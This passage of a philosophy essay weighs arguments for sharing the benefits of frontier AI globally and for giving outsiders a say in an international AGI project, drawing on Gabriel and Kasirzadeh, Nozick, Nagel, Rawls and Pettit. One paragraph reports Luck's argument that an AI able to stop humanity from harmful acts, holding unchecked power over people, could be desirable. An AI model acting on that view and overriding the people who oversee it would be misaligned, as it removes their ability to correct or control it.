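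**Beneficence.** If people can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, they ought to do it. Developers should therefore spread the benefits of their technology, since they can often do so with little sacrifice. This argument covers every kind of benefit and sets no limit on how much they should share. But frontier AI is extremely expensive to build, so the sacrifice may not be small. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that what matters is the size of the sacrifice relative to the gain.

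That answer may demand too much. If a company could bring the world $10 trillion of benefits by giving up $100 billion, it would lose only 1% of what the world gained, but it would still lose $100 billion. Judging the cost relative to the gain makes a modest principle nearly as demanding as the view that everyone must always do the most good possible, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh avoid relying on because so many people reject it. They acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost always matters. The argument is strongest for a model that already exists, because serving another user costs little.

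**Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Nobody chooses where they are born, and it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own. Fortunate people should help correct this, and advanced technology is a powerful way to do it. The argument applies to everyone and doesn't depend on extreme poverty, though it grows stronger as the world becomes more unequal.

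A critic can accept that this is unfair and still deny that it gives anyone a duty. If a flood destroys one village and spares the next, the people in the second village have done nothing wrong. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that fairness gives weighty reasons to act, and they also rely on their other arguments. They say people should share technology even though they could send money, because rich countries are not sending enough money and so more of the responsibility falls on those who can help in other ways. A developer might reasonably complain that this punishes it for other people's failures.

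**The shared stock of knowledge.** AI depends on centuries of mathematics and science, including the logic of Leibniz and Boole. Science is a common enterprise, and people who take from its stock of knowledge are supposed to add to it. AI developers take a great deal, so they should give something back. A second version of the argument concerns people who contribute now, such as rare-earth miners, teachers, and taxpayers who fund research. If they get less than a fair return, they have a claim to more.

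An example in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) counts against the first version. Neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. Somebody who has enjoyed listening doesn't thereby owe a day's work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies are not passive listeners, because they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. This seems right, but it leaves open how much they owe and in what form. DeepSeek, for example, could argue that it meets its obligation by publishing its weights.

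Some people, such as babies and the inhabitants of remote islands, also probably have not contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to include everyone. That is a sensible rule for a fund, but it makes some people's claims depend on poor records. If RadicalxChange is right that developers can estimate what each group's data is worth, the case for including people who supplied none weakens. One way to restore it is to hold that humanity owns natural resources in common, so everyone should receive a return when companies use them to build AI.

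**Unjust economic rules.** States enforce the rules of the world economy with sanctions, and those rules shape the lives of people who never agreed to them. Institutions with this much power should meet standards of justice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think today's institutions fall far short, with 650 million people hungry and 150 million children stunted. They partly blame trade rules that protect rich countries' industries and the practice of letting whoever rules a country sell its resources. Everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares responsibility for fixing it, especially those who gain most from it or have the most power to change it. AI developers gain a lot from the current system and have a lot of power to change it.

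This argument gives nearly everyone a claim, but only while the injustice lasts. It also seems to support making trade rules fairer before providing free AI. The reply is that governments are failing to reform the rules, and technology can reduce the harm in the meantime.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the five arguments together show that everyone should get "something significant", though they don't think any one of them establishes the whole claim. This standard rules out keeping a beneficial technology secret for a century, as happened with forceps, but it is less help in judging a real plan. Under the windfall clause, a company earning 2% of world output would pay each person about $25 a year, and the five arguments don't settle whether that is significant.

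### Inventors' rights and rewards

Nozick also discussed a case much like the forceps, in which a medical researcher makes a drug from materials anyone can get and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Nozick thought the researcher wrongs nobody, because other people are no worse off than if he had never made the drug. By this standard, the Chamberlens were entitled to keep their forceps secret, however many women died, but they would have had no right to stop Palfijn from using his own. Nozick also thought a patent should last only about as long as it would have taken somebody else to make the invention independently. Under that rule, a patent on an AI model that rivals match within months would be very short.

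Nozick's theory also forbids anyone to take ownership of natural resources in a way that leaves others worse off than if the resources had stayed open to all. A person who owns the only water hole in a desert therefore can't charge whatever he likes. This rule could matter a great deal if one country claimed most of the sun's energy. It wouldn't help the clerks in Nairobi, because Nozick didn't count losing out to a better competitor as a harm of this kind.

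Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that an exclusive right can rest on the inventor's work alone. Owning something gives everyone else a duty to keep away from it, and it is hard to explain how one person's work creates that duty. It is harder still when many people contributed to the invention.

A less sweeping objection is that people will build less if others take the gains. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion on each of five projects and only one succeeds. That one has to earn $50 billion for the laboratory to break even. A government that looked only at the success might think $15 billion was a generous return on $10 billion and take the rest, and then nobody would fund the next five projects. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that innovators need a fair return for this reason. The objection limits how much others can claim, and perhaps how soon, but it gives no reason for the developer to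 keep gains beyond a fair return.

### Stronger duties to fellow citizens

Nagel (2005) argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* that demands for economic equality arise only under a common sovereign. A state forces its laws on its citizens and claims to act in their name, so it has to justify large inequalities to them. No such authority exists between countries, which leaves only bargaining and humanitarian concern. On this view, the US government would have to justify fortunes made from AI to a poor American but not to a poor Kenyan, who could still ask for help against hunger or early death.

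David Miller reaches a similar conclusion from nationality. He argues in *Justice for Earthlings* that principles of justice always belong to a particular social setting, and that national boundaries make global justice different from justice at home. Cambridge University Press's introduction to the book also rejects the idea that one principle, such as correcting bad luck, could capture everything people mean by justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) notes that nationalists of this kind accept some global duties but think people owe more to their compatriots.

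The political philosopher John Rawls took a middle position. He wanted inequality within a country to benefit its worst-off members, but he did not apply that rule between countries. He thought peoples should help others that lack the conditions for a decent political system. Once every country had one, he saw nothing unjust in some being far richer than others, partly because he thought a country's wealth depended mainly on its political culture. That premise looks less plausible if a country's income comes to depend on whether it owns AI.

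Critics of these views point out that nationality is as much an accident of birth as race or social class. Defenders reply that trade alone doesn't create a common society, since the spice trade didn't unite East and West. Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, argue against Nagel that some duties beyond humanitarian aid can exist without a world state. Their position seems the most useful for AI, because a treaty that stopped other countries from training frontier models would go well beyond trade but fall well short of a government.

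Even the limited views hold that outsiders are owed something. Nagel, Miller and Rawls could all support free medical AI for Malawi. They would disagree with Gabriel and Kasirzadeh about whether Malawi still had a claim once its people had decent lives and institutions.

### Hazardous technology

Unlike the forceps or the seat belt, an AI model might help somebody make a weapon. Publishing that model's weights could harm the people the developer meant to help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept restrictions in such cases and suggest providing services that carry less risk. For example, a developer could keep the model private and supply the vaccines it designs.

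This addresses the danger but leaves the developer in control of the model. The more hazardous AI becomes, the more likely outsiders are to receive its benefits in a form that someone else can withdraw. A population could then receive everything the five arguments require and still depend entirely on whoever provides it.

### Rich without a say

In a hypothetical country of 20 million people, everyone receives $30,000 a year from a foreign AI project. The project's AI also runs the hospitals and the power grid, better than local officials ever did. Nobody has mistreated these people, but they have no influence over what the AI does. They cannot refuse it, because the project controls the electricity and would not let them build a system of their own.

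Their claim to material benefit has been met in full. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh deliberately separate that claim from a right to help govern the technology, which they think people probably also have. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) applies to AI the philosopher Nancy Fraser's division of justice into distribution (who gets what), recognition (whom others treat as an equal) and representation (who takes part in decisions). The imaginary country does very well on distribution but has no representation.

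Philip Pettit's theory of domination explains why this might be wrong even if the project never does any harm. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference as removing one of a person's options, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. One agent dominates another by having the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not it uses that power. His example is an employer who could fire workers for their political opinions but chooses not to, so the workers can speak only with the employer's permission.

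A slave's owner may happen to be kind and leave the slave alone for life, but it would be absurd to call the slave free. This is Pettit's best-known reply to the common view that freedom only requires that nobody actually interferes, and *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater, 2020) examines it.

The same reasoning applies to whole countries. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) argues that people under a benevolent colonial government are unfree, and that foreign states, multinational companies and international agencies can dominate a people from outside. Outside control over a government matters because it becomes control over its citizens' lives. Pettit's test is whether a country's representatives can talk frankly to others without sounding like supplicants. The imaginary country would probably fail this test, since it could lose $600 billion a year if its finance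 minister offended the project.

A right to refuse would be useful if the country could exercise it, but it would help very little if refusing meant that the hospitals closed. The project would have far less power if the country's own doctors and engineers could take over within a month.

However, domination may not always be bad. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that people living under a friendly superintelligence would be like the pets of a kind owner. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that by the same argument, believers would have a reason to wish that God did not exist. He imagines a future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury, and thinks it would be better if an AI could stop humanity from doing so. Parents also have power that their children cannot check, and few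 people want to abolish it.

Luck admits that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be good enough to deserve such power. His defence is weaker still for the imaginary country, because an aligned AI does what its owners intend, so the country depends on the goodness of a foreign company or government.

### Who should take part in a decision

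Pettit asks that citizens share control over the government on equal terms and can challenge its decisions in court, in the media or on the streets. He does not require that everyone get their way, since citizens disagree and no government could satisfy them all. The system should be fair enough that those who lose can put it down to bad luck. If a town gets a prison that nobody there wanted, its residents should have good reason to think this wasn't due to officials' hostility to them. Majority voting alone would not ensure this, because a permanent minority could lose every time.

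A more direct idea is the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it. That would give nearly everyone on Earth a say in when to deploy AGI. Nozick objected that the principle goes too far. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. The principle therefore needs some account of which decisions belong to the person who makes them. An AI company would say that decisions about its products are of this kind, and its critics would reply that deploying AGI is very different from choosing a spouse.

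A narrower version gives a say only to people who are subject to a power. Pettit discusses the philosopher Niko Kolodny's version, which holds that anyone under a great and inescapable power should have as much opportunity as anyone else to influence how others use it. A French developer that had to obey a limit on training could then demand a say in that limit. The clerks in Nairobi, who lost their jobs to AI but received no orders, could demand a say only under the broader principle.

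Kolodny is more deeply concerned with people being inferior to one another. Pettit objects that on this account goodwill can remove the problem. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has legal power over his wife Nora. If he sincerely regretted that power and never used it, Kolodny would apparently have no complaint, while Pettit would still want to change the law. An AI project with kind directors and no outside checks raises the same disagreement.

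### The shares reserved for outsiders

Intelsat for AGI would reserve 10% of its equity for countries in good standing. Forethought explains that the plan deliberately gives countries other than the US influence over only a few decisions, because this might secure most of the advantages of an international project while the US runs it from day to day. The theories lead to very different judgments of the reserve.

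| Theory | Would generous payments without a say be enough? | Judgement on the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's claim | Yes, though people may have a separate right to a say | Good in principle, but it misses people in countries that lose good standing |
| Nozick | Yes, and usually more than anyone owes | A gift, or compensation if members force others to stop training |
| Nagel | Yes, unless the project comes to rule outsiders | More than humanitarian concern requires |
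| Rawls | Yes as to money, if every country has decent institutions | Generous, but outsiders should help to set terms that bind them |
| Pettit | No | Of little help while members can take the shares away |
| All-affected principle | No | Far too few votes |

The claim Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe belongs to individuals, but their access to the benefits depends on their country's good standing. If a dictator secretly trained a forbidden model, everybody in the country would lose the benefits, including people who had no way to stop it. Honouring the claim would mean continuing to supply them with medicine and other essentials, perhaps through aid organisations, and punishing the government in some other way.

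Nozick's view of compensation supports the project less than it first appears to. He thought that people who forbid others to do something merely because it might be dangerous must compensate them for the disadvantage. If the members used force to stop a French company from training a frontier model that might have been safe, they would owe it compensation. Malawi, which could not have trained one, would get little or nothing on this ground. The reserve does almost the opposite, because it pays by population and number of countries, regardless of what each country has given up.

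Compared with Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, Rawls would ask for less money for outsiders but more respect for them. One of his principles is that peoples are equal and "parties to the agreements that bind them". Under the draft treaty, outsiders must accept training limits written by others. Forethought's proposal treats whether a country is in good standing as a major decision, so the nine founders could decide it by themselves. An outsider that displeased all nine could lose its shares with no independent body to hear its case. Pettit would object to the founders having this power even if they never abused it.

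The imbalance is starkest under the all-affected principle. The founding countries have roughly 760 million people, about 9% of the world's population, and would hold 67% of the equity and the votes that go with it. The other 91% of people would have 10% of the equity, plus whatever their governments could afford to buy.

Nagel's history of the state suggests one reason for outsiders to support an unjust project. Rulers usually built effective power first, and their subjects demanded justice later. He expects global justice to develop in the same way, through institutions that begin without legitimacy. The original Intelsat became fairer when its members renegotiated the American share of the vote. But rulers have usually granted such demands because they needed their subjects, and AGI might remove that need.

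Outsiders would be safer if they had some protection from the start. An independent court could decide who was in good standing, a trust could hold the shares so that the founders couldn't cancel them, and any new restriction on outsiders could require a majority of outsiders' votes. None of these protections would give anyone a copy of the model weights, so the danger of spreading hazardous technology isn't a reason to reject them.
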